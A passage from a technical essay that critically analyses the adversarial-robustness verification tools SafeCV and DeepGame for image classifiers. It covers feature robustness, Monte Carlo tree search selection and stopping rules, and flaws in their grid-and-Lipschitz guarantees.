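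The upper end can also be uninformative. In the four-pixel game, an adversarial Player II can raise pixel 1 whenever Player I picks F and pixel 3 whenever Player I picks G. Both moves make the network more confident in A, so play always runs out of budget. The interval then runs from 0.141 to somewhere above 0.3, and its upper end reflects only Player II's freedom to make harmless changes. Wicker and colleagues used a cooperative Player II in their experiments.

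### Feature robustness

In DeepGame's competitive version, Player I picks features to keep adversarial examples as far away as possible, while Player II still looks for the nearest one. The resulting distance is the image's feature robustness. In the four-pixel game it is 0.224, which Player I secures by picking F every time. If Player I started with G, Player II could lower pixel 3 and reach an adversarial example at distance 0.141 on the next turn, whichever feature Player I picked.

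Wu and colleagues use the example of a picture of a cat outdoors, divided into four features, and measure distance by the number of changed pixels. If any pixels can be changed, two are enough to alter the class, so the maximum safe radius is 2. If the changes must stay within one feature, it takes three pixels in the sky, three in the cat, four in the trees or five in the grass. Player I therefore chooses the grass, and the feature robustness is 5.

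What this means depends on the distance that the search covers and on how much an attacker may change:

- If the search covers only four pixels, it finds no adversarial example in the grass. The feature robustness is then "more than 4", and the grass counts as a robust feature.
- If the search covers ten pixels and the attacker may change seven, every feature is fragile.
- If the search covers ten pixels and the attacker may change four, adversarial examples exist, but confining the changes to the grass prevents them. Wu and colleagues call their existence "controllable".

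The example counts pixels because that is easy to follow, although Wu and colleagues say that their guarantees do not extend to L0.

Feature robustness is never smaller than the maximum safe radius, because confining changes to a feature cannot make an adversarial example easier to reach. It therefore doesn't provide a safety margin against an attacker who can change any pixel. In the cat picture, such an attacker needs to change only two pixels, however robust the grass is. Feature robustness is the largest of the four numbers, but Wu's argument for the measure applies to the smallest, 3. Wu argues, correctly, that if the least robust feature can withstand a certain amount of change, so can all the others. Feature robustness has a narrower use, which is to show whether an image has any region where changes of a given size are harmless.

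### Adding up steps or measuring the end point

The formal definition of feature robustness does not quite match the game that is supposed to compute it. Wu and colleagues define it recursively. If the image x is not yet adversarial, then

FR(x) = max over features λ of min over changes from x to x′ within λ of ( ‖x − x′‖ + FR(x′) )

and FR is zero once the image is adversarial. If changes within a feature cannot reach an adversarial example within the budget d, that feature's value counts as more than d. The definition thus adds up the lengths of the steps, whereas the game's reward is the straight-line distance between the original image and the last one.

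If each step is a single move of the game, it has length τ in L1, L2 and L∞, so the sum is τ times the number of moves. This equals the L1 distance, but not the L2 distance. The three moves in the table above add up to 0.3, while the final image is at an L2 distance of 0.224 from the original. The gap grows with the number of pixels changed. If 100 pixels change by τ each, the sum is 100τ and the L2 distance is 10τ.

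However, the definition as written allows larger steps. Player II may change any number of pixels in the chosen feature at once, and by any amount. Going straight to an adversarial example is never longer than going there in stages, and it gives Player I no chance to pick another feature on the way. Player II therefore does best with a single step, and the sum has only one term, the end-point distance. The recursion reduces to finding the shortest distance to an adversarial example within each feature and taking the largest of these distances. Wu and colleagues mention this as a "simpler variant" of the problem and use it for the cat picture, but it gives the same value as their full definition. For the four-pixel image, the shortest distances are 0.224 for F and 0.141 for G, so the feature robustness is 0.224, the same as in the game.

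The definition and the game do not always agree, because in the game Player I picks again after every small move. Suppose four pixels are split into two features of two pixels each, and the network changes its answer only when both pixels of the same feature have increased by at least one step of 0.1. Under the definition, Player II raises both pixels of the chosen feature together, at an L2 distance of 0.141. In the game, Player I picks one feature, waits for Player II to raise a pixel there, and then picks the other feature. Player II then has to change a third pixel to complete a pair, which raises the distance to 0.173.

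This contradicts Wu and colleagues' theorem that the game's value equals the finite-grid version of feature robustness. Their proof treats the order of moves as irrelevant because the reward depends only on the final image. But the order matters to Player I, who can use each new turn to block a change that Player II has half finished. The game's value can therefore be higher than the value in the definition, but never lower, because Player I can always stay with a single feature.

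Wu's thesis repeats the definition, the reward and the theorem unchanged. The problem does not affect DeepGame's published results, because the tool computes bounds for each feature separately and then takes the largest.

### Games between an attack and a classifier

In other research on adversarial examples, the game is usually between an attacker and a defender who chooses the network. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) describes adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, as a zero-sum game of this kind. In DeepGame's competitive game, Player I is a much weaker defender, who can restrict where changes fall but cannot alter the network. The cooperative game corresponds to only one part of the usual attacker-defender game, the attacker's best reply to a fixed classifier on one image.

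Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study a game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks a rule for moving every possible input by up to ε. The attacker's payoff is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In a pure equilibrium, neither side randomises and each side's choice is the best response to the other's. They prove that no such equilibrium exists if the attacker's payoff includes even a small penalty for moving inputs.

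Each side's best reply undermines the other's choice. Suppose the penalty depends on how many inputs the attacker moves. The attacker then moves only the inputs close enough to the class boundary to cross it. This removes the original class's inputs from a strip on one side of the boundary, so even a few inputs of the other class form the majority there. The defender's best reply is to assign the strip to that other class, after which the old attack is no longer the best one.

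Pinot and colleagues show that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. Their mixture classified 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training. According to *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), when both sides can randomise, the lowest error rate the defender can guarantee equals the highest that an attacker can force without knowing which classifier it faces.

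In SafeCV and DeepGame, the players take turns and both see the current image, so Player I always has a deterministic best strategy that depends only on that image, as both papers prove. The value of best play is a distance for one image and one network, whereas an equilibrium of the attacker–defender game describes which classifier to deploy and what error rate to expect from it.

A recent example shows how much depends on whether one side sees the other's move. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, study attackers who cannot access the target network and prepare adversarial examples on a substitute. Each side chooses between an ordinary network and a defended one, built to resist attacks. For one attack, VNI-FGSM, the target network misclassified these percentages of ImageNet images:

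| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

In every cell of the table, one player would do better by switching. If the attacker uses a defended substitute, for example, the defender does better with an ordinary network, but the attacker would then switch to an ordinary substitute. At the equilibrium, the defender uses an ordinary network 21.53% of the time, the attacker uses an ordinary substitute 5.28% of the time, and the error rate is 36.07%. If the defender has to announce a fixed choice in advance, the best one is the defended network, and the error rate rises to 36.41%. On CIFAR-10, the same attack leads to a pure equilibrium in which both sides use defended networks, so announcing the choice does not raise the error rate.

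## Monte Carlo tree search over image changes

SafeCV and DeepGame both explore their game with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method also used in programs that play Go. MCTS keeps a partial tree of the moves it has tried, finishes each play with random moves, and uses the results to decide which part of the tree to extend next. Given unlimited time, DeepGame's search would find the nearest adversarial example on the grid of steps. In practice, a run visits only a tiny part of the tree, so its result depends on how the search chooses branches and when it stops.

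### One iteration on the four-pixel image

Each node of the tree is a state of the game, and the root is the original image. At each node, DeepGame stores the number of plays that passed through it, the sum of those plays' final distances, and the best image found below it.

As before, the four-pixel image has the features F (pixels 1 and 2) and G (pixels 3 and 4), steps of 0.1 and an L2 budget of 0.3. The first iteration could go like this:

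1. Selection walks down from the root, choosing one child at each node, until it reaches a node without children. At the start the root has none, so selection stops there.
2. Expansion adds a child for every possible move. Player I moves first, so the children are F and G.
3. Simulation plays at random from each new child until the play ends. Suppose that the play from F lowers pixel 1 and then pixel 3, which puts the image in class B at a distance of 0.141. The play from G raises pixel 3 four times and ends over the budget, at 0.4.
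4. Backpropagation (unrelated to the method of that name for computing derivatives) adds each result to the new child and to every node above it. F now has one visit and a sum of 0.141, G has one visit and a sum of 0.4, and the root has two visits and a sum of 0.541. The root also stores the image at 0.141 as the best so far.

If the next iteration selects F, expansion adds Player II's four moves as children of F and runs a random play from each. On an MNIST digit with ten features, expanding one feature adds about 157 children and starts as many random plays, with a query to the network at every step. Wu and colleagues report that an iteration typically takes minutes.

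SafeCV uses the same four stages, but its reward is 1/D. In its random plays, Player I picks keypoints with probability proportional to their response strength, and Player II samples pixels from the Gaussian mixture.

### Choosing a branch

A child with good results so far deserves more visits, but a child with poor results and few visits may just have had unlucky random plays. The standard way to balance the two is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. UCT always takes the child with the highest value of

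average reward + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of visits to the child and N the number of visits to its parent. The second term is a bonus for neglected children. It shrinks with each visit to the child and creeps up while the search goes elsewhere, so every child eventually gets another turn.

SafeCV uses this formula with 1/D as the reward. DeepGame gives each child the weight

v = d·n/r + √(2 ln N / n)

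where d is the distance budget and r the child's summed distances. Since r/n is the child's average distance, the first term is the budget divided by that average. Here are the weights for a budget of 10 and a parent with five visits:

| Child | Visits n | Summed distances r | Average distance | d·n/r | Bonus | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 20 | 5 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 2.90 |
| Right | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.25 | 1.79 | 3.04 |

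The right child has the worse average but the higher weight, because the search has tried it only once. UCT would therefore take it, but DeepGame draws a child at random with probability proportional to its weight, so it takes the right child 51% of the time and the left one 49%.

The two rules differ more as visits accumulate and the bonuses shrink. If the averages stay at 5 and 8, DeepGame's weights settle at 2 and 1.25, and the worse child keeps receiving 38% of the visits. Under UCT, its share would shrink towards zero. When there are many children, even a good one can receive few of DeepGame's visits. For example, a child with an average distance of 2, among 156 others that average 8, ends up with 2.5% of the visits.

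The usual argument that UCT converges therefore doesn't apply. In UCT, almost all visits eventually go to the best child, so the parent's average approaches the best child's value, and the same happens one level up. In DeepGame, the parent's average continues to mix the values of good and bad children. The distance that DeepGame returns can still converge, because it comes from the stored best image and not from the averages. Every child also keeps a positive chance of selection, so given unlimited time, the search will expand any finite tree completely with probability 1.

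The size of the first term also matters because the bandit rule behind UCT assumes rewards in a known, fixed range, such as 0 to 1, as Asai and Wissow (2024) point out in *Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classical Planning*. DeepGame's first term starts near 1 and has no upper limit. With a budget of 10, a child with an average distance of 0.2 gets 50 and a child with an average of 0.5 gets 20, and a bonus of 3 or 4 cannot close that gap. UCT's rule would neglect the second child for a very long time, but DeepGame's sampling still gives it more than a quarter of the visits. A reward of 1 − D/d would have stayed within the range, except in plays that exceed the budget.

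SafeCV has the opposite problem when it counts changed pixels. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, but on large images they are tiny. Suppose one child leads to adversarial examples with 113 changed pixels and another to examples with 143, both distances that Wicker and colleagues report for ImageNet photographs. The rewards differ by less than 0.002, and a child needs millions of visits before its bonus is that small. Until then, the rewards have little effect on which child the formula selects, and nearly all the guidance comes from SIFT.

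### Averages when only the minimum counts

Both tools choose branches by their average result, although the goal is to find the smallest distance. In the earlier example, one feature leads to a distance of 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, and another always leads to 0.3. With a budget of 1, DeepGame's first term is 2 for the first feature and 3.3 for the second, so the search favours the second even though the nearest example is in the first. This does limited harm here, because the first feature still gets over a third of the visits and the search needs to reach 0.1 only once to record it. The harm is greater when the good result lies many moves down and random play rarely reaches it.

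UCT uses the average to estimate the best value, and the estimate becomes accurate once the search concentrates on the best moves. A search could instead pass the minimum up the tree. Asai and Wissow study this option in classical planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They note that the regret proofs for UCT's bandit rule depend on the mean, and that earlier planners passed up the minimum without statistical justification. They provide a justification based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima. With 10,000 nodes per problem, their new search solved 23.4 more problems than the best earlier bandit rule they cite.

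Rules aimed at the extreme do not always do better. In the same experiments, searches built on "max-k" bandits, which try to maximise the single best reward, solved over 300 fewer problems than the new one. The planning programs also used estimates of the remaining cost rather than the outcomes of random plays, so the results may not carry over to images. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) compromises by using an average with an adjustable exponent that gives extra weight to the best results. Its convergence guarantee holds for any exponent.

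### Committing to a move

SafeCV also departs from UCT when the time for the current move runs out. It makes the child with the best average reward the new root, discards the other branches and continues from there. A search for adversarial examples doesn't have to commit to a move this way, as a Go program does when its opponent is waiting, but doing so leaves more of the remaining time for the deeper levels of the tree.

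The order of moves does not affect the final image, so committing to a move rules out only the adversarial examples that do not contain it. These can include the nearest one. Suppose the search on the four-pixel image commits to raising pixel 2. One further step can then lower the logit of A to zero but not below it, so the nearest adversarial example within reach takes three steps in total and lies at a distance of 0.173. The nearest one on the whole grid lies at 0.141 and does not involve pixel 2.

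With a fixed time per move, SafeCV therefore loses even the guarantee that comes from expanding the whole tree, because it never revisits a discarded branch. The guarantee holds only if each stage runs until the averages rank the children correctly. In the main MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, the time limits were 20 and 60 seconds. DeepGame avoids this problem because it keeps the original image as its root throughout.

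### What "asymptotically optimal" means

Wicker and colleagues say that the search finds "asymptotically optimal strategies", and Wu and colleagues make the same claim for DeepGame. Both rely on the tree being finite, which it is as long as the rules forbid moves that undo earlier ones. A search that expands the whole tree has visited every image on the grid within the budget, and so has found the nearest adversarial example among them. (Images between the grid points need a separate argument.)

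This property is weak and doesn't depend on the selection formula. Breadth-first search has it too, as does a program that picks every move at random. Users need to know whether MCTS reaches the result sooner than these methods, and the tree being finite doesn't establish that.

The search tree for an image is too large to expand fully. Its estimated number of nodes is the number of possible moves raised to the power of the longest play's length, which gives 1,000²⁰ (10⁶⁰) for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁰) for ImageNet. At a billion nodes per second, expanding the smaller tree would take more than 10⁴³ years. The ImageNet estimate assumes plays of at most 100 moves, but four of SafeCV's published examples on VGG16 took between 113 and 287 moves.

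Much of the tree is duplicated, because changing the same pixels in a different order produces the same image. Five of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit can be chosen in about 2.4 × 10¹² ways, but each set can be picked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, which gives about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sequences. A set of 20 pixels has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The search that Wu and colleagues describe treats the same image as a different node each time it arrives by a different route, so results from one copy are not used at the others. Chess programs avoid this by storing positions in a table and looking them up when they recur. Such a table would help here too, although dividing 10⁶⁰ nodes by 10¹⁸ still leaves 10⁴².

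### How badly UCT can do

A good selection rule might make full expansion unnecessary by searching the right part of the tree early, but on some trees UCT searches the wrong part first. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an example in which the tree is a chain of D nodes. At each node, the search can leave the chain and collect a reward or continue to the next node. The reward for leaving is 1 − 1/D at the first node, 1 − 2/D at the second, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing to the end gives a reward of 1, the highest in the tree.

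With D = 25, the exits pay 0.96, 0.92, 0.88 and so on. Every step along the chain makes the results look worse, until the last step makes them better than anything else. At each node, continuing has an average reward at least 1/D below that of leaving, as long as the search has not yet reached the end. UCT continues only if the bonus makes up this difference, which requires

√(2 ln N / n) ≥ 1/D, or N ≥ exp(n / 2D²)

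The number of visits to a node must therefore be exponential in the number of visits to the next one. This holds at every level, so the exponentials are nested. Coquelin and Munos also tried a larger bonus, √(√N / n), which reduces the wait to a double exponential in D.

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) repaired an oversight in the earlier proofs. For the larger bonus and D = 25, it puts the time to reach the best reward at more than 10¹⁰⁰ rounds, while breadth-first search would need 2²⁵ steps, or about 34 million. Standard UCT takes even longer, at least e to the power e²⁵ rounds for a chain of only 16 nodes. The paper also proves a double-exponential wait for the selection rule of AlphaGo and its successors.

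An image would produce something like this chain if the first few changes towards its nearest adversarial example made random continuations end further away. That could happen where several pixels affect the class only in combination. It is not known how common this is on real networks, but UCT's record elsewhere suggests that the worst case is not typical. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) observes that the exponential bounds do not explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of iterations.

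Predicting which trees suit MCTS is hard even for board games. In *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games*, Soemers, Bams and colleagues (2024) recorded matches between 61 programs, 60 of them variants of MCTS, in 1,494 games. They then trained a model that used hundreds of properties of each game to predict the results of two-player matches between the MCTS variants. Results ranged from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the model's average error on unseen games was 0.43, compared with 0.59 for always guessing the mean.

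DeepGame's random sampling undermines UCT's convergence argument but helps on the chain. The two options at most nodes have similar averages, so a search that samples in proportion to those averages continues along the chain about half the time. The number of rounds it needs to reach the end should grow roughly like 2^D, which is exponential but worse than breadth-first search by at most a modest factor. Orseau and Munos mention another solution, which is never to visit the same final state twice. Their lower bounds do not apply to such a search, and the rule would be easy to implement for images because a given sequence of changes always produces the same result. The published algorithms for SafeCV and DeepGame do not include it.

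Coquelin and Munos propose safer selection rules. One applies the bandit formula directly to the leaves and gives each inner node the highest bound among its children. This avoids the nested exponentials, but the guarantee still depends on the number of leaves. Another cuts off poor branches early if the user can supply a limit on how much leaf values differ within a branch.

### Guarantees for a finite number of plays

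In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) explain that the original convergence proof for UCT has a gap. The proof requires large deviations from the expected result to become exponentially rare, as they do for averages of independent draws. But the results at a node are not independent, because they depend on choices further down the tree that change as the search gathers more results.

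Shah and colleagues close the gap by making the bonus grow like N^(1/4) / √n. After a million visits to the parent, a child with a single visit gets a bonus of about 32, leaving constants aside, compared with 5.3 under UCT. The search therefore returns to rarely visited children much sooner. For trees of fixed depth with deterministic moves and exact values at the leaves, they prove that the expected error in the root's average falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of plays, so halving the error takes four times as many plays.

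The theorem offers little help in practice, although the game seems to fit its setting because image changes are deterministic and the number of moves is finite. Neither tool uses the new bonus, and DeepGame does not take the highest-scoring child. The proof also assumes that each node has a unique best child. If the nearest adversarial example changes two pixels, the search can start with either of them, so some node on the way has at least two equally good children. This may be only a technical obstacle. The constant in front of 1/√m is a more serious one, because it grows with the number of children and with the inverse square of the gap between the best child and the next best. With 157 children, many of them nearly equal, the constant can be very large.

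Later work has mostly extended the theory to harder settings. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves convergence when the search optimises a measure of risk instead of the mean. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) covers planning with hidden information and continuous spaces, which the theorem of Shah and colleagues excludes. Image search on a grid needs neither extension and would gain more from a bound that stays useful with thousands of moves and a few hundred iterations.

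### When to stop

Since neither tool can finish searching its tree, both papers propose a stopping rule called 1/ε-convergence, which ends the search when the best adversarial example has not improved for 1/ε iterations. Wicker and colleagues used values of ε such as 0.1 and 0.05, which stop the search after 10 and 20 iterations without improvement. This ε is not a margin of error, so a run that stops with ε = 0.05 may be any distance from the minimum.

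The main demonstration uses two MNIST digits, a 2 that the network ends up classifying as a 7 and a 6 that ends up as a 5. Both searches settled on two-pixel changes in fewer than 50 iterations, and Wicker and colleagues say they confirmed that these were optimal. If distance means the number of changed pixels, this is easy to check, because SafeCV sets a pixel to 0 or 1, which leaves at most 2 × 784 = 1,568 single-pixel changes to rule out. No check is needed for the traffic-light images on which the search found a one-pixel change within eight simulations, since an adversarial example must change at least one pixel.

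Larger changes are harder to check by brute force. The paper's appendix shows similar curves for two digits with six changed pixels, but confirming that six is the minimum would require ruling out all of the roughly 7.8 × 10¹³ five-pixel changes. For a photograph of a shark, where the adversarial example changes 113 pixels and the plot covers 20 simulations, the only evidence of convergence is a flat curve.

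This evidence is weaker than it looks because of how Wicker and colleagues plot the curves. They show the best distance so far, the distance found in the current iteration and the average over the last ten iterations, and they treat the average moving closer to the other two as a sign of convergence. However, when an iteration finds no adversarial example, the program returns the best earlier one, so ten failures in a row would also make all three curves coincide.

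Even without this quirk, a plateau is evidence only that improvements are rare at the current rate of search. If each iteration has a 5% chance of finding a closer example, 20 iterations in a row will miss it 36% of the time, and with a 1% chance they will miss it 82% of the time. Twenty failures therefore rule out, at the usual 95% level, only chances above about 14%. This calculation assumes that the iterations are independent. The evidence is weaker if they aren't, since a search that has settled on one branch may spend all 20 there while the better example lies in another. In Coquelin and Munos's chain, the extreme case, UCT collects the second-best reward in the tree on its first round and then finds no improvement for longer than any computer could run.

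Statistically sound stopping rules exist for tree search. *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) repeatedly samples leaves with noisy rewards to decide whether the root's value is above or below a given threshold, and it stops once the evidence is strong enough for a chosen probability of error. But in the image game, a leaf returns the same distance every time, so all the uncertainty comes from leaves the search has not visited, and sampling visited leaves again does not reduce it.

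Once MCTS has found an adversarial example, it provides a valid upper bound at every moment of the search. Wu and colleagues prove that this bound never gets worse as the search continues. In a competitive game on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship, for instance, DeepGame's upper bound on the feature robustness fell from 2.38 to 1.94 and then to 1.75 over three iterations. These values do not show how far the bound would eventually fall. Determining that requires a lower bound, which MCTS does not compute.

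## What the guarantee requires: grids and Lipschitz constants

Even a search that visits every image on the grid can miss a nearer adversarial example between the grid points. On the four-pixel image, steps of 0.1 give an L2 distance of 0.141 instead of the true 0.094. In the DeepGame paper, Wu and colleagues prove a theorem that limits this error if the grid is fine enough for the network. However, no grid can meet this condition in a region that contains an adversarial example, so the theorem can establish that a region is safe but not how far away the nearest adversarial example is.

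### Lipschitz constants and margins

A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function can change. Wu and colleagues write N(α, c) for the network's confidence that image α belongs to class c. The number ħ_c is a Lipschitz constant for class c if

|N(α′, c) − N(α, c)| ≤ ħ_c · ‖α′ − α‖

for every pair of images α and α′. Any larger number is then a Lipschitz constant too, but the smallest one is the most useful. All the common types of layer have such a constant, so the image classifiers in the paper have one as well.

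The Lipschitz constant depends on how distance is measured. In the four-pixel classifier, the logit of A changes by at most 3 per unit of L1 distance (the largest weight), 4.24 per unit of L2 (the Euclidean length of the list of weights) and 8 per unit of L∞ (the sum of the weights' absolute values). With two classes, softmax reduces these slopes by a factor of at least four. The smallest Lipschitz constants for the confidence in A are therefore 0.75 in L1, 1.06 in L2 and 2 in L∞, and they are the same for B because the two confidences add up to 1.

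The confidence margin of an image is the confidence in its top class minus the confidence in the runner-up. For the original four-pixel image it is 0.599 − 0.401, or about 0.197. The class can change only if the margin falls to zero, and the margin can fall by at most 1.06 + 1.06 = 2.12 per unit of L2 distance, so no image within 0.197 / 2.12 = 0.093 of the original can be in class B. This lower bound on the maximum safe radius is close to the true value of 0.094 and took a single query to compute.

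A deep network is harder to bound this way because its Lipschitz constant has to allow for the steepest part of the whole function. The safe ball around one image may therefore be far smaller than the true safe region. A grid of points can cover a larger region with many small balls, because each point has its own margin and safe ball.

### From a grid to a region

The τ-grid contains every image in the region whose pixels differ from the original's by whole numbers of steps of size τ. It divides the region into cells with sides of length τ. For an image with n dimensions (784 for an MNIST digit, and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph with its three colour channels), the diagonal of a cell in the L_k distance is

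d(k, τ) = n^(1/k) · τ

which is nτ in L1, √n · τ in L2 and τ in L∞. The proof has three steps:

1. Balls of radius ½·d(k, τ) around the grid points cover the region. If every pixel of an image is rounded to the nearest grid value, no pixel moves by more than τ/2, and n changes of that size add up to a distance of ½·n^(1/k)·τ.
2. If the margins are large enough, each ball lies in one class. Wu and colleagues call a grid point a misclassification aggregator if it is itself misclassified whenever any image in its ball is. In other words, if the network classifies the grid point correctly, it also classifies everything in the ball correctly.
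3. Suppose that the nearest adversarial example is at distance r. Some grid point lies within ½·d(k, τ) of it, and that grid point must be misclassified too if it is an aggregator. The nearest adversarial example on the grid is therefore no further away than r + ½·d(k, τ). It cannot be nearer than r, because it is an adversarial example itself.

The Lipschitz constants provide a test for the second step. Between the centre of a ball and its edge, the margin can fall by at most the sum of two constants times ½·d(k, τ). The theorem therefore requires

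d(k, τ) ≤ 2g(α′) / max_c (ħ_own + ħ_c)

at every grid point α′, where g(α′) is the margin there, ħ_own is the constant for the class the network gives to α′, and c runs over the other classes. If this holds and the grid search finds its nearest adversarial example at distance D, the maximum safe radius lies between D − ½·d(k, τ) and D.

The first step has a small flaw at the edge of the region, where a point's nearest grid point may lie just outside the region and so be excluded. For example, in an L2 region of radius τ over two pixels, moving each pixel by 0.707τ gives a point on the edge. This point is 0.765τ from the nearest grid points inside the region, but the balls have a radius of only 0.707τ, so none of them covers it. Adding the grid points that lie up to ½·d(k, τ) outside the region repairs the proof, and the argument below assumes they are included.

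The theorem does not cover L0, because an image can be far from every grid point under that distance. If every pixel of an MNIST digit is slightly off the grid, the image is at an L0 distance of 784 from every grid point. Wu's thesis attributes this to the Lipschitz inequality failing for L0, but the inequality holds with a constant of 1, because a confidence never changes by more than 1 and two different images differ in at least one pixel.

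### How large the error would be

The possible error, ½·d(k, τ), grows with the number of dimensions in L1 and L2 but not in L∞:

| Distance | MNIST, any τ | MNIST, τ = 1/255 | CIFAR-10, any τ | CIFAR-10, τ = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 392τ | 1.54 | 1,536τ | 6.02 |
| L2 | 14τ | 0.055 | 27.7τ | 0.109 |
| L∞ | τ/2 | 0.002 | τ/2 | 0.002 |

A step of 1/255 is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. With steps of that size, the L2 error for MNIST would be small compared with 28, the longest possible distance between two images. With large steps, the bound is useless. Wu's thesis gives τ = 1 as DeepGame's setting in the comparison with other attacks, which would put the L2 error at 14, half the longest possible distance. That comparison counted changed pixels, so the theorem did not apply to it.

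### Why the condition excludes adversarial examples

The problem is in the second step. In L2, the ball around a grid point of an MNIST digit has radius 14τ, but neighbouring grid points are only τ away. The ball therefore contains all these neighbours and every other grid image that differs from the centre by one step in up to 196 pixels.

The theorem requires every grid point to be a misclassification aggregator. The original image is a grid point that the network classifies correctly, so the network must also classify the neighbouring grid points correctly. They are aggregators too, so the same holds for their neighbours, and so on. Single steps within the region can reach every grid point, because a path that only moves pixels away from their original values is never farther from the original image than its endpoint is. The network therefore classifies every grid point correctly, along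 with every point in the ball around it. These balls cover the region, so it contains no adversarial example.

This argument follows from the published definitions and requires only that ½·d(k, τ) be at least τ. This condition holds in L1 with two or more dimensions and in L2 with four or more, so it holds for any real image.

In L∞ the balls have a radius of τ/2 and do not reach the neighbouring grid points, so the argument has to use the margins. Suppose P and Q are neighbouring grid points in classes A and B respectively. The theorem's condition requires A to lead B by at least ½τ(ħ_A + ħ_B) at P, and B to lead A by at least as much at Q. A's lead over B must then fall by at least τ(ħ_A + ħ_B) between P and Q. This is also the largest fall the Lipschitz constants allow, because P and Q are only τ apart.

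The two requirements can both hold only if they are exactly equal and both confidences change at their maximum rate all the way from P to Q. This is impossible if either constant is even slightly too large. It is also impossible with exact constants in a ReLU network with a softmax output. Along a straight line through the image space, the logits of such a network are piecewise linear, and softmax turns each sloping piece into a curve, so a confidence cannot rise or fall at a constant rate. Neighbouring grid points must therefore have the same class in L∞ as well, and again the whole region must be safe. In L1 and L2, the condition requires a fall n^(1/k) times as large over the same distance, so the calculation rules out a change of class in more than one dimension.

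In the L∞ case, dropping the margin test and requiring only that the grid points be aggregators is still a severe restriction. It allows a change of class between neighbours only if the boundary lies in the half nearer to the misclassified point. In a linear classifier, a correctly classified grid point is an aggregator only if its class stays the same when every pixel changes by τ/2 in the harmful direction at once. For the next grid point to be misclassified, a change of τ in a single pixel must shift the logit at least as far, so that pixel must carry at least half of the total weight. In the four-pixel classifier, the largest weight is 3 out of 8, which is too small. In an MNIST classifier, one pixel would have to carry as much weight as the other 783 together.

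The four-pixel image also shows how the condition fails in L2. With τ = 0.1, the balls have a radius of 0.1. Lowering pixel 3 by one step gives an image still in class A, with a logit of 0.1. Lowering pixel 1 by one step as well changes the logit to −0.1 and the class to B. The second image lies in the first one's ball, so the first is not an aggregator. The grid's actual error, 0.141 − 0.094 = 0.047, is still below the theorem's limit of 0.1, but the theorem does not guarantee this. On another network, a small region of class B could lie between grid points close to the original, with the nearest misclassified grid point much further away.

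Wu and colleagues' theorem on feature robustness has the same condition, which again can hold only if the region has no adversarial example. Feature robustness then exceeds the budget whatever the features are, so the theorem isn't needed to estimate it.

The later versions do not correct the problem. The lemmas and the theorem are unchanged in a journal manuscript that Wu and colleagues prepared in May 2019, and Wu's thesis repeats them with the same proofs. The aim was, if anything, more ambitious than the theorem. In the lecture slides *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Huang looks for a condition on τ under which the nearest adversarial example on the grid is exactly as far away as the true nearest one.

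### What the theorem can certify

The theorem is still useful for testing safety, because a region contains no adversarial example if every grid point in it passes the margin test. A user can keep reducing τ until the search finds a misclassified grid point or every grid point passes. One of these must eventually happen, except when the region only just touches the boundary between classes. Wicker and colleagues had already proposed such a procedure for SafeCV.

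Repeating the test with regions of different sizes bounds the maximum safe radius from both sides. The largest region that passes gives the lower bound, and the nearest adversarial example found so far gives the upper bound. The gap between the bounds depends on the results and can be much larger than ½·d(k, τ).

For the four-pixel image in L2 with τ = 0.01, a grid point passes if its margin is at least 0.0212. Every grid point within 0.084 of the original image passes, and the balls around these points cover everything within 0.074 of it. This takes about 25,000 queries and gives a worse bound than the 0.093 obtained from the original image alone. The extra grid points add nothing here because the classifier is linear, so along the most harmful direction its margin falls about as fast as the Lipschitz constants allow. They help only where the network's output changes more slowly than its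 Lipschitz constant allows.

A two-sided estimate is also possible if we ignore adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with low confidence. If an adversarial example has a margin greater than ½·d(k, τ) times the sum of the two largest Lipschitz constants, the nearest grid point must be in the same wrong class. A full search of the grid will then find an adversarial example at most ½·d(k, τ) further from the original image than this one. On the four-pixel image with τ = 0.1, the margin has to exceed 0.212, and the nearest image in class B with such a margin is at a distance of 0.196. The nearest adversarial example on the grid must therefore be at a distance between 0.094 and 0.296, and its actual distance is 0.141. This result is weaker than the one Wu and colleagues set out to prove, because an adversarial example with a tiny margin may be much closer than any that the network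 misclassifies with high confidence.

The size of the grid is a separate obstacle. Wu and colleagues prove that the time to solve the game grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of grid points also grows steeply with the Lipschitz constant. Doubling the constant halves τ, which multiplies the number of grid points in a region of fixed size by about 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, for an MNIST digit. Elsewhere in the paper, Wu and colleagues describe the number of grid points as inversely proportional to the constant. Wu's thesis corrects this to "proportional", which still greatly understates the growth.

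### SafeCV's earlier condition

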